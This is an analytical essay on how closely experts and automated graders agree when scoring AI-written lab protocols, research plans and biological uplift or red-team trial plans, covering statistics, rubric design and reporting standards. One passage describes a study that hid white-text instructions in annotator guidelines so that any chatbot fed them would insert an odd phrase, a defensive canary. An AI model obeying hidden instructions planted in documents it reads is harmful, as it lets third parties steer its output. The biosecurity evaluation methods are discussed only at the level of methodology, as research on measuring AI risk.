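Much of even this agreement probably comes from the scientists' preference for ProtoPilot. They chose it over each rival in 78 to 92% of comparisons, which puts its average rank near 1.9 out of 7. If they had given it that average rank and ordered the other six at random, W would still have been about 0.46, so they seem to have agreed little on how to rank the others.

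The three scientists also differed over how often ProtoPilot deserved first place. One put it first for 28 of the 34 requests, another for 31, and the third for only 13, so the last two must have disagreed about whether it was best on at least 18 requests. Jiang and colleagues attribute the spread to individual "stringency thresholds", but severity can't change a ranking. The third scientist seems more likely to have valued something different, or to have seen little difference between the best few systems. No other system got more than seven of that scientist's first places, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

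Experts have also judged plans for machine-learning research this way. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write such plans and asked 25 experts to compare them with those it wrote before training. Their guidelines for annotators planned for 500 research goals, but the finished study covered 100, with three experts on each and 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in all.

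Grading conditions were close to ideal. The experts knew the topic and knew that an average graduate student in machine learning would carry out the plan. The ten-point scale came with descriptions, so that an 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. After catching an annotator handing the work to a chatbot in a pilot, the team hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, including one to insert an odd phrase, which would show up in the answers of anyone who pasted the guidelines into a chatbot. This precaution matters for measuring agreement because graders who all consult the same model will tend to agree whether or not the model is right.

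The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements. When all three chose the same plan, the trained model won 31 to 2. The experts could have produced a similar split without any shared view of particular pairs of plans. If each independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, all three would choose it for 0.7³ = 34% of goals and all three would reject it for 0.3³ = 3%, or about 34 to 3 over 100 goals.

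If every expert always picked a winner, the 33 unanimous goals are slightly fewer than independent choices would produce, and kappa is −0.06. But an expert could also give both plans the same score, and a goal with such a tie could not be unanimous. If 11 goals included a tie, the experts agreed exactly as often as expected by chance. If 40 did, kappa would be about 0.29. The actual kappa can't be calculated from the published results, because the paper's analysis of agreement compares language models with the experts and with one another, but not the experts with each other.

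This is low for experts who had so much time and guidance. It may be partly because the plans were similar in quality, with average scores of 7.3 before training and 7.9 after it, which made it hard to choose between them. Goel and colleagues describe the comparison of single plans as quite subjective.

An older study of research proposals found similar agreement. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 79 researchers in language technology review proposals by people and by an AI system, without knowing which were which. The study measured agreement by splitting each proposal's reviewers into two groups and testing whether one group's best and worst quarters of the proposals matched the other group's judgement. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gave 66% for papers submitted to a large machine-learning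 conference in 2021. Reviewers have to imagine more when they judge a proposal than a finished paper, which would account for some of the difference.

### Correctness, completeness and feasibility

The protocol studies don't show whether experts agree more about some criteria than others, which would be useful to know. If experts agreed on correctness but differed on feasibility, for instance, a laboratory could ask an outside expert about the first and its own staff about the second. Jiang and colleagues' scientists scored protocols from 1 to 5 for clarity, completeness, correctness, consistency and format, but not feasibility, and the paper gives only the average scores. ProtoPilot's averages were all between 4.50 and 4.93, so there was little variation for the scientists to agree or disagree about.

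The study of criticisms of *Nature*-family papers measured agreement on each criterion, but there was no clear order from highest to lowest agreement there either, because the criterion with the lowest agreement depended on the agreement coefficient.

The closest evidence on how well graders agree about plans comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, in which AI agents chose experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained a simulated chemical reaction. Two researchers with chemistry expertise, both labmates of the paper's authors, separately read 60 pieces of the agents' reasoning, six from each of ten models, without knowing which model had written each piece. They gave each piece two scores of 0, 1 or 2, one for experimental design (how directly the experiment tested the difference between the remaining mechanisms) and one for predictive reasoning (how specifically the agent predicted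 what each mechanism would do).

In the paper's example of the design criterion, two agents had narrowed the question to the same few mechanisms. One proposed starving the reaction of its starting material, because one of those mechanisms would then stall while others kept going. The other proposed adding some of the final product, which had no direct bearing on the difference it was trying to test. A chemist can see that the first experiment is better, but it is less obvious whether the second deserves a 1 or a 0.

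When the two chemists scored single pieces of reasoning, their scores correlated at 0.73 for design and 0.65 for prediction. The confidence intervals (0.51 to 0.90 and 0.45 to 0.81) overlap so much that agreement could easily be higher for prediction than for design. Both correlations are much higher than the 0.24 between ProtoPilot's graders, perhaps because the chemists applied a three-level scale with written descriptions to a narrow task, and perhaps because colleagues from one laboratory think alike. Neither criterion corresponds exactly to correctness, completeness or feasibility.

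Goel and colleagues' experts did judge feasibility, and they preferred the trained model's plans on that criterion in only 36% of judgements. They preferred them in 44% of judgements for clarity of execution, 73% for soundness and 77% for meeting the stated requirements. Training had evidently made the plans more thorough and more complicated. Two experts could therefore agree on every criterion and still choose different plans overall, because one cares more about thorough controls and the other about what a student can finish. Separate scores for each criterion would at least make that kind of disagreement visible, which a single approval does not.

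Written instructions also don't reliably determine how strictly experts grade. Under the guidelines, experts were supposed to be strict and mark a requirement as unmet if the plan had any relevant weakness, but they were generally lenient and counted imperfectly addressed requirements as met. They marked 80% of requirements as met for the trained model's plans and 74% for the original model's.

### When somebody runs the plan

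Agreement is at best indirect evidence that graders are right. Carrying out the plans is a better test, but few studies have done so at scale. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested research proposals this way. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal written by either a person or an AI. Each researcher carried out the proposal and wrote a short paper, which took more than 100 hours on average. New reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

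In the 2024 study, reviewers rated the AI's proposals as more novel than the human ones. After researchers carried out the proposals, the AI's scores fell further than the human scores on every measure, and its lead disappeared. The later reviewers were judging finished projects, so some of the drop may be due to how well people did the work, but the first reviewers still seem to have overrated the AI's proposals as a group. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have made the average more stable but would not have corrected the overrating.

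Running a protocol can also expose problems that no one could have found by reading it. In one of ProtoPilot's experiments, the robot workflow had to put newly assembled DNA into bacteria and grow them on plates containing ampicillin, an antibiotic that should kill any cell without the DNA. Colonies appeared even on the control plate, which should have stayed empty, and the other plates were too crowded to pick out single colonies. ProtoPilot attributed the failure to inactive ampicillin and too much liquid on the plates. The second attempt used fresh plates and a smaller volume, and it worked.

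A careful grader might have questioned the volume, but couldn't have told from the protocol's text whether the laboratory's batch of antibiotic still worked. Jiang and colleagues don't report what any scientist thought of the protocol before it was run, so the case can't count as a success or a failure of expert review. It does show that a run can fail without the grader having made an error, just as BioPlanner's successful one-hour freezer test didn't prove that a grader was skilled.

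### Why averages agree better than single plans

For the chemists in *Beyond Accuracy*, the correlation for predictive reasoning rose from 0.65 on single pieces of reasoning to 0.94 on the ten models' averages. Most of that increase is an arithmetic effect of averaging and doesn't mean the chemists judged any better.

Suppose that a score is the sum of three parts, which are how good the AI system is, how good this plan is compared with the system's other plans, and the grader's own error. Let their variances be 0.25, 1 and 1. Two graders who read the same plan share the first two parts and differ only in the third, so

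correlation on single plans = (0.25 + 1) / (0.25 + 1 + 1) = 0.56

If both graders average their scores for each system over the same 30 plans, differences in plan quality and the graders' errors largely cancel out, so the variance from each shrinks to 1/30 of its single-plan value. The variance between systems remains 0.25.

correlation on system averages = (0.25 + 1/30) / (0.25 + 1/30 + 1/30) = 0.89

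If all the parts are normally distributed, the graders would disagree on which of two systems is better in about 15% of comparisons, and on which of two single plans from different systems is better in 31%.

This explanation works only if a grader's errors are independent from plan to plan. They may not be, because AI systems have recognisable styles. One grader might consistently like a system's long explanations, while another finds them tiresome. Averaging doesn't remove that kind of disagreement. The table shows what happens when a quarter of the error variance comes from graders' tastes for particular systems, with the total variance held at 1.

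| Plans averaged per system | Correlation if all errors are independent | Correlation if a quarter of the error variance is taste for a system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

So agreement on single plans can't be used to predict agreement on systems, or vice versa. For example, the chemists' scores for experimental design correlated at 0.73 on single pieces of reasoning but only at 0.60 on the models' averages, the reverse of the pattern in their scores for prediction. This could be because the chemists favored different models, but with only ten models it could also be chance. The confidence interval for the 0.60 runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

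When averaging works, it can support a firm conclusion about systems even if the graders hardly agree on individual plans. Goel and colleagues' experts may have agreed on individual pairs of plans no more often than chance, but 300 of their judgements left almost no doubt that, overall, they thought training had improved the model.

Two reviewers whose scores for single plans correlate at 0.56, as in the first calculation, would often disagree about which plans to approve, even if they were equally severe (correlations ignore differences in severity). If each refuses the 15% of plans they score lowest, then when one refuses a plan, the other also refuses it about 42% of the time. Choosing a better AI system reduces the number of refusals but not the disagreement about them. Each reviewer would refuse about 7% of the plans from a system one standard deviation above the average, and when one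 refused a plan, the other would refuse it only about 28% of the time.

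## Agreement between experts and automated graders

In most recent benchmarks, a language model scores the protocols because there are too many for experts to read. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 13,410 answers, ten from each of nine models to each of 149 questions about adapting laboratory protocols. At 45 minutes per judgement, the time reported in Goel and colleagues' study, one expert would need about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to grade every answer once.

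GPT-5.6 Terra graded them instead, although it was also one of the nine models under test. Scientists with PhDs reviewed the questions and rubrics. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two grader models and found no significant difference in their scores. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one grades as an expert would.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological misuse. Under its checklist, studies graded by people should report how closely the graders agreed, and studies graded by a model should report whether the model was compared with human graders or other automated ones. A study with an automated grader needs to report both, because the grader's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing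 how closely the experts agree with one another.

### How closely any grader can match an expert

Imagine an automated grader that gives every plan exactly the average score that a very large panel of experts would give it. It still wouldn't match any single expert, because each expert's score contains some error. If those errors are independent and similar in size, and two experts' scores correlate at *r*, then

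correlation between the ideal grader and one expert = √r

| Correlation between two experts | Correlation between the ideal grader and one expert |
|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |

The graders' rankings in ProtoPilot correlated at about 0.24, so an automated grader that correlated at 0.49 with one grader's rankings would be about as good as possible. The same 0.49 would be poor if the experts correlated at 0.80. An automated grader can also match an expert better than a second expert does, even without more expertise in biology, if its scores are less erratic.

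In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), human experts and an automated grader answered the same rubric questions about plans for analysing health data. The automated grader gave the same answer as an expert 82.4% of the time, and the experts matched each other 82.2% of the time, so the grader agreed with experts about as often as they agreed with each other. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out online research, the automated graders fell 12 to 17 percentage points short of the best human agreement.

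Experts may accept an automated score that they would not have given themselves, as with the confirmed scores for BioMARS 2.0. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators with business-school grading experience scored answers before seeing the automated scores, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.54. Yet once they saw the automated scores, the annotators called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. The 0.54 could be close to the highest correlation possible if the annotators' scores correlated with each other at only 0.3, but a reader who saw only the 96% would infer much closer agreement than the independent scores support.

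### The petunia and the unnamed vector

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, described an early method for grading whole protocols automatically. The paper appeared in December 2024 in the *Science of Evaluations* series from the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute.

A model writes a protocol for a long laboratory task, and the automated grader scores it from 0 to 10 using a rubric. Each score adds requirements to those of every lower score. The grader works upwards until the protocol fails a requirement, then returns the last score reached. The score is meant to reflect how likely the protocol is to work. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential, and one that scores 5 or above counts as feasible.

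The grader scores each solution ten times, and the median is the reported score. This makes occasional errors less likely to affect the score but frequent errors more likely to. If the grader misses a requirement in 30% of runs, independently each time, the chance that it does so in at least six of ten runs is only about 5%. If it misses the requirement in 70% of runs, the chance is about 85%.

On a ladder, one requirement can also determine the score. Pencharz and colleagues describe two solutions that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With it, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. If an expert and an automated grader disagreed only about whether the better solution had that component, one could score it 2 and the other 8. Their scores would differ much less on the method's separate partial-credit measure, which counts everything the solution got right.

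Two experts check the automated grader by grading five randomly chosen solutions per task, all from those it marked feasible. This can reveal infeasible solutions that the grader passed, but not feasible ones that it failed. Missing the second kind of error matters because, as Pencharz and colleagues warn, the grader will give a valid approach a low score if the rubric doesn't list it.

One task was to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the modification spread to other plants. The rubric's solution is to put the resistance gene into the DNA of the chloroplasts. Petunias inherit chloroplasts from the mother plant, so the gene doesn't spread through pollen. The automated grader rated 86% of the solutions from o1-preview, the best model tested, as feasible. But experts downgraded more than 70% of a small sample of the task's feasible-rated solutions. If they graded five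 solutions, as planned, they downgraded four or all five.

A common reason was the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required solutions to name the vector, but some specified only a generic one. The experts enforced this requirement, while the automated grader tended to be more lenient. The experts were following the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion, so the 70% doesn't mean that they expected those protocols to fail in the laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many solutions scored below 5 or how often the two experts agreed with each other.

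The automated grader also had faults that were more clearly errors. Even after tuning, it occasionally credited solutions with information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts.

### What a rubric settles

A protocol may not need to name the vector. An experienced plant biologist could probably choose a suitable one without being told, though a newcomer might be stuck. Pencharz and colleagues leave the question open. They suggest removing the requirement if the experts think it is unnecessary, or stating in the rubric that a generic vector is wrong if the experts insist on it.

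Either revision to the rubric should raise agreement, but the number of plans that pass would differ. Suppose ten plans are sound except that seven use a generic vector. Without a rule, one expert passes all ten and another passes only the three that name a vector, so they agree on three. Both would pass only those three if the rubric required a name, and all ten if it said no name was necessary. Agreement is 100% under both rules, so it can't show which rule is right. If the name does matter, the lenient rule leads both experts to approve seven defective plans.

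Agreement also tends to rise when a rubric covers less. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* removed 7 of 33 rubric questions, which concerned hard-coded values and the distribution of the data, to make its automated grader more reliable. That may have been sensible, but the scores no longer cover those topics.

*ResearchRubrics* tested a simpler scale, on which graders marked each criterion as met or not met, with no partial credit. Agreement between human and automated graders rose by about 20 percentage points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good answers from bad. However, much of the rise may come from having fewer labels, since a grader who picks at random would score about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two.

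Rubrics can still help graders, including by specifying who will carry out the protocol. But whoever writes the rubric makes decisions that each reviewer would otherwise make, so a mistake in the rubric will affect every grader who follows it. AISI's threshold for feasibility came from a small group of experts, and Pencharz and colleagues would have preferred the consensus of a larger group.

AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, still treats 5 as the threshold on a ten-point rubric but uses two grading models. AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the rubric scores. These tests could show whether a protocol with a generic vector works, at least for the person who carried it out.

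### Claims of parity

RAND, an American research organisation, has also built an automated grader for biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it to score the answers of 11 language models, including protocols for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary investigations suggested that the grader had reached parity with human experts, but they said that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study. RAND's summary gives no figures for how closely the grader matched the experts, how closely the experts agreed with one another, or how well the grader performed on new protocols. It also does not specify whether "parity" refers to average scores or to scores on individual protocols. The grader and the experts could give the same average score and still disagree about many individual protocols.

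Another RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of instructing automated graders on four expert-graded datasets, two of them in biology. Giving the model the whole rubric at once worked best. On average, its scores were closer to the experts' than the baseline graders' scores were, by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. Splitting the rubric into a structure of smaller criteria did worse, so a more elaborate rubric doesn't necessarily bring a grader closer to experts.

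The experts' own errors limit how closely an automated grader can match a single expert's scores. In the earlier example, where one grader's standard error was 1.6 points out of ten, even the ideal grader would differ from a single expert by about 1.3 points on average. Dev and colleagues compared their best grader with nonexperts in a small pilot. Reproducing experts' scores as well as a nonexpert does is not the same as performing as well as an expert, and the report urges benchmark developers to check their automated graders against domain experts before using them.

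Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, measured agreement on single plans. In their benchmark, SCOPE, language models design experiments for published machine-learning papers without seeing the original designs. GPT-5.2 compares each plan with the original and scores six aspects from 0 to 5. One human expert scored plans for 60 tasks with the same rubric. The team revised the rubric and GPT-5.2's instructions where the two sets of scores differed systematically, aiming for a weighted kappa of at least 0.75 on every aspect. The final values ranged from 0.726 to 0.803, with two of the six aspects just below the target.

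Kappa compares scores plan by plan, so it would be low if the graders disagreed much, even if their average scores were close. However, the quadratic weights make one-point differences count for little. A bigger problem is that the team describes no test on new tasks, so the final values seem to come from the same 60 tasks that guided the revisions. Suppose the true kappa for one aspect is 0.68 and each revision only shifts the measured value at random, with a standard error of 0.07, similar to the published standard errors. One attempt would reach 0.75 about 16% of the time, but at least one of five independent attempts would do so 58% of the time. This example probably exaggerates the problem, since some revisions must have helped and results from the same tasks aren't independent. Setting some tasks aside for testing would have given a fairer estimate, though an imprecise one with so few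 tasks.

Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that their grader is about as reliable as a second human rater, but they describe no second human rater. Two experts might have reached a kappa of 0.5 or 0.9 on these plans. Revising the rubric to suit one expert may also have built that expert's habits into the grader. The grader could then agree with that expert more closely than a colleague would, but agree less closely with the colleague.

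In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did have two experts score each audited response. They introduced one error into each of 2,000 protocols, for example by changing an incubation temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C, and asked AI systems to repair them. Two language models scored every repair 0, 1 or 2. Eight biologists then audited 30% of the responses without knowing which system had produced them or how the automated graders had scored them. Across protocol repair and three other tasks, the experts' average scores differed from the automated ones by −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points. The team doesn't describe adjusting the graders to fit these experts, so the audit is closer to a fresh test than SCOPE's.

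But the averages can be this close with almost any amount of disagreement about individual repairs. Suppose the automated graders give full marks to 47 of 100 repairs and zero to the rest, and the experts give full marks to 46. The averages differ by one point whether the experts chose 46 of those 47 repairs or 46 entirely different ones.

Even a small average gap could matter when two systems have close scores. The basic version of LabCompiler scored 46.9 out of 100 for repairs, 1.5 points ahead of the best general-purpose model. If the automated graders scored LabCompiler 1.5 points too high but did not overrate the other model, that lead would disappear. LabCompiler scored 54.0 when it had a memory of lessons from earlier repairs, and a bias of that size would not erase this larger lead.

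Li and colleagues probably have the data to measure how closely experts agree. If the audit covered all ten systems' repairs of the 2,000 protocols, about 6,000 repairs received two independent expert scores each. Their description of the audit doesn't include how often the two scores matched.

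## Red-team and uplift trials: how experts' scores are combined

Experts also grade plans to find out whether AI could help people carry out biological attacks. In a red-team trial, researchers play the attackers and write a plan. An uplift trial compares people who have a particular language model with people who have only the internet or some other tool. Nobody carries out the plans, so the experts' scores are the main result. An AI company may rely on these scores when it decides whether to release a model.

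RAND had eight experts score and discuss the plans, OpenAI had one expert score them and another confirm the scores, and the AI company Reflection used a single expert. The RAND and OpenAI trials tested models from 2023, so their results are outdated, but their methods of combining scores are still worth examining.

### Eight experts and two kinds of feasibility

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial. Fifteen teams each wrote a plan for one of four invented scenarios. The main comparison covered 12 of the teams. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models.

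Four biology experts rated each plan's biological feasibility, and four security experts rated its operational feasibility, on a scale from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each feasibility score was the average of only four experts' ratings.

The combined score, which RAND calls viability, is the geometric mean of the two averages:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

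Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's two scores with a geometric mean because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both parts gets 3.0, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, although the ordinary average is 3 in both cases. The formula doesn't fully enforce this requirement, because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. A plan that scores 1 and 9 also gets 3.0, even though a 1 means that the plan can't work at all.

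The formula also gives grading errors more weight in the weaker half of a plan. One team's plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability score of 2.37. One more point from the biology experts would have raised that score by 0.81, compared with 0.25 for one more point from the security experts.

### A first place without a discussion

The experts first scored the plans on their own. They then met for two days, discussed each plan and gave final scores. Discussion lowered the assessment scores by more than 0.50 on average.

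One team started and finished late, so only two biology experts and two security experts graded its plan, and the plan never went through the formal discussion. The plan had the highest viability score of the 15, at 5.24, and the runner-up scored 5.11.

The two plans had tied on biology at 5.50, and the late plan led on operations by 5.00 to 4.75. It would have come second if one of its two security experts had given it one point less, for a viability of √(5.50 × 4.50) = 4.97, or if discussion had lowered both its feasibility scores by 0.50, for a viability of 4.74. The reported drop is an average for assessment scores, not for the combined score, so it can't establish what would have happened to this plan. But the plan's first place may well be a result of the procedure. Its lead over the other teams with the same scenario, the best of which scored 3.57, is too large for the procedure to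 explain.

The main comparison covered 12 plans, all of which went through discussion, and did not include the late plan. Among the 12, the plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Mouton and colleagues say that the experts were "initially in general agreement on most of the cases" and that discussion changed scores only modestly. They don't publish the first scores or their spread, even in the endnotes. "General agreement" could mean that scores were within one point or within three. The average drop of 0.50 could mean that all four experts lowered their scores by half a point, or that one lowered a score by two points and the others didn't change theirs. The drop is modest on a nine-point scale, but it is more than twice the difference the trial found between plans made with and without a model.

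### Better judgement or social pressure?

At the meeting, the expert who had given a plan the lowest score spoke first and explained that score. The expert who had given the highest score went next, and the others then added anything that was missing.

Suppose four experts first score a plan 2, 5, 5 and 6, then change their scores to 2, 3, 3 and 4 after discussion. The average falls from 4.5 to 3.0 and the scores move closer together. The three who lowered their scores were right to do so if the lowest scorer had noticed a fatal flaw that they had missed. But the scores might have changed in the same way if the lowest scorer had misread the plan and argued confidently, so closer agreement after discussion doesn't show which happened.

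The fall in RAND's scores fits the first explanation reasonably well. Sharing information will tend to lower scores because an expert can point to a flaw and convince colleagues, while it is much harder to show that a plan has no flaws. However, the lowest scorer always spoke first, which could also have lowered scores. Having the highest scorer speak first for half of the plans would have helped to separate the two effects.

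RAND calls its procedure a Delphi method, after a technique for pooling expert opinion that it developed during the Cold War. In the classic version, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, then answer again. RAND's experts instead met in person, and those who gave the highest and lowest scores had to defend them in front of colleagues.

Whether experts share their views anonymously or face to face may affect their accuracy. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), RAND's Norman Dalkey reported experiments in which groups estimated quantities whose true values were known. Anonymous feedback improved the groups' accuracy more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often reduced it. Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) was more sceptical of Delphi, the anonymous method. It found no evidence that shared information produced the consensus in Delphi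 panels and attributed that consensus mainly to pressure to conform.

Neither result applies directly to attack plans. Dalkey's participants were mostly students guessing at figures, and they had less information to share than a biologist who can point to the line where a plan fails. Still, both results are a reason not to treat convergence as proof of accuracy. Having two panels discuss the same plans separately would be a more informative test. If the graders within each panel agreed but the two panels gave different scores, much of the agreement would have come from the group rather than the plan.

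Mouton and colleagues suggest that future panels could save time by discussing only plans whose scores differ widely. This would probably resolve most visible disagreements, but if all the experts missed the same flaw in a plan, they would never discuss it.

McCaslin and colleagues note that recruitment can introduce selection bias into Delphi panels. Four of the eight experts on RAND's panel worked for RAND or were affiliated with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the same two organisations supplied all 45 red-teamers.

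### One expert scores, another confirms

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant had five tasks, so there were roughly 500 answers to grade.

An expert from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, using a detailed rubric for each task. A second outside expert then confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The two experts did not see whether a participant had used GPT-4.

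This blinding prevents experts from deliberately or unconsciously favouring one group, but it may not have been perfect, because answers from people with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed. An expert could sometimes have guessed which group an answer came from. OpenAI acknowledges that the higher completeness scores may partly reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found out. Blinding can't fix this, because graders see only the written answer.

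As with BioMARS 2.0, the confirmed scores don't show how closely the experts would have agreed if they had scored independently. An expert who would have given an answer an 8 may accept a 7, and that difference could matter because OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 or more as the threshold for increased concern.

Even a count of the scores that the second expert changed would not measure independent agreement, because it would depend on how large a difference had to be before the expert objected. The automated grader may catch slips, but it doesn't measure agreement between experts either. OpenAI could have estimated agreement with little extra work by having the second expert score 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the first scores.

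A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the later steps in that category. As with AISI's rubric, two experts who disagreed about a single requirement could therefore have given scores several points apart.

Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with access to GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, and more people reached the threshold of 8 on almost all tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI still thought GPT-4 might help experts somewhat, whereas RAND had found no advantage. The possible reasons OpenAI gave for the difference included its different rubric, larger sample, different tasks and use of a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

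### One expert and twenty plans

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with only one grader. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. Ten used Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3.

Outside experts helped write a rubric of 14 pass/fail indicators and gave more weight to those that mattered most for success. The weighted indicators made up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence of stages. One subject-matter expert then applied the rubric to all 20 plans.

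Seventeen plans scored zero. The average was 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi user's plan scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that plan, the Kimi average would have been 1.1. Almost all of the difference between the models therefore depends on how one expert scored one plan.

A second expert might have confirmed the score of 56 or failed that plan at an early stage. They might also have given points to some of the 17 plans that received none, especially if the first expert was strict about what counted as a pass. Detailed pass/fail criteria probably left less room for such differences than a nine-point scale would have. But Reflection's account of the trial includes no second set of scores or agreement figure, so the size of any remaining differences is unknown. A second reading of all 20 plans, at 45 minutes each, would have taken 15 hours.

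Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and not statistically significant, and treated the trial as only one piece of evidence about biological risk. It still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because it had no group without a model and so many of the scores were zero. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from below 1% to about 45%.

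For security reasons, the rubric also left out several key indicators, so the scores do not reflect whether a plan got those points right.

Criteria went missing by accident in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, with or without access to several language models. Access to the models roughly quadrupled the overall odds of a correct answer. The exception was a virology task lasting up to 13 hours, on which people without the models averaged 0.582 and people with them averaged 0.534, a difference that was not significant.

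The rubric for the last part of this task had ten criteria. Three concerned a section missing from the human participants' instructions, so the study scored people on the other seven. Language models that did the task alone had the full instructions and were scored on all ten. A person who met six criteria would score 6/7, or 0.86, while a model that met only the same six would score 0.60. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fair comparison would require regrading the models' answers on the same seven criteria.

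The omission affected both groups equally, so it can't explain why the models didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had less to contribute because everyone received the key scientific paper in advance. Noisy grading may also be a cause, but this is hard to assess because their paper's notes on this task explain the criteria without giving the number of graders or how closely they agreed.

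### What a reporting standard would reveal

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has three requirements for evaluations graded by people. A report can earn full, half or no credit for each.

For half credit, a report must give the graders' qualifications and affiliations, describe their instructions, say whether they were blinded, and state whether agreement was high. For full credit, it must also give the number of graders, how the evaluators recruited them, how many scored each answer independently, how they settled disagreements, and a suitable agreement statistic, such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. If there are too few answers for a meaningful statistic, the report should say so and describe the disagreements in words.

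| | RAND | OpenAI | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | eight, with professions and degrees | a virologist from Gryphon Scientific and a second outside expert | one subject-matter expert |
| Independent scores per criterion | four for most plans, before discussion | one | one |
| Blinded to model use | not stated | yes | not stated |
| Disagreements | discussion, then new scores | second expert reviews the first score | no second score |
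| Agreement | "general agreement", without a statistic | not measurable from confirmed scores | not measurable with one grader |

RAND's remark about general agreement would meet the minimum for half credit on that requirement, though it tells readers little. RAND and OpenAI published their trials before STREAM existed, so it would be unfair to fault them for not following it. STREAM's first version was also designed for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that it isn't sufficient for red-team exercises or uplift trials.

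The standard gives an invented example of good reporting in which three experts grade each answer and their scores differ on 23% of questions. They discuss these for 15 minutes and drop any on which they can't agree, which removes 7% of the answers. A benchmark with hundreds of questions can probably spare them, but in Reflection's trial, dropping a single disputed plan could have removed nearly all of the difference between the models. A trial should therefore also publish the experts' first scores, including those for answers on which they never agreed.

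### How noisy grading hides a real effect

Random grading errors don't change the average difference between two groups much, but they spread the scores within each group further apart. This makes a real difference harder to distinguish from chance. If the true effect is *d* standard deviations, then

effect visible in the scores = *d* × √reliability

Suppose a model raises the quality of people's plans by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, in a trial with 25 people in each group. The table shows this case with a reliability of 0.35 for one grader's score, as in the earlier example, and assuming that graders' errors are independent.

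| Graders averaged | Reliability | Chance of a significant result | People per group needed to match perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 37% | 71 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 51% | 48 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 63% | 37 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 70% | 31 |
| perfect grading | 1.00 | 79% | 25 |

With one grader, the trial would miss this large effect more than half the time. Adding three graders helps about as much as nearly doubling the number of participants, and is likely to be cheaper when each participant spends days on a plan.

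Grading noise can also distort a comparison based on a threshold. Suppose that true scores average 5 without a model and 6 with one, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. About 7% of the first group and 16% of the second would have true scores above 8. If grading adds errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the shares graded above 8 rise to 12% and 22%. More answers look worrying, but the second group's share is only 1.8 times the first's instead of 2.4 times.

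More graders can't make up for too few participants. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between their teams mattered much more than access to a model, and even perfect grading wouldn't remove those differences. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better, so RAND's result is compatible with a model that made plans noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues estimate that their trial could have detected an effect of about 1 point, and that detecting an effect of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large. But the required sample usually grows with the inverse square of the effect to be detected, which would mean about 20 times as many teams.

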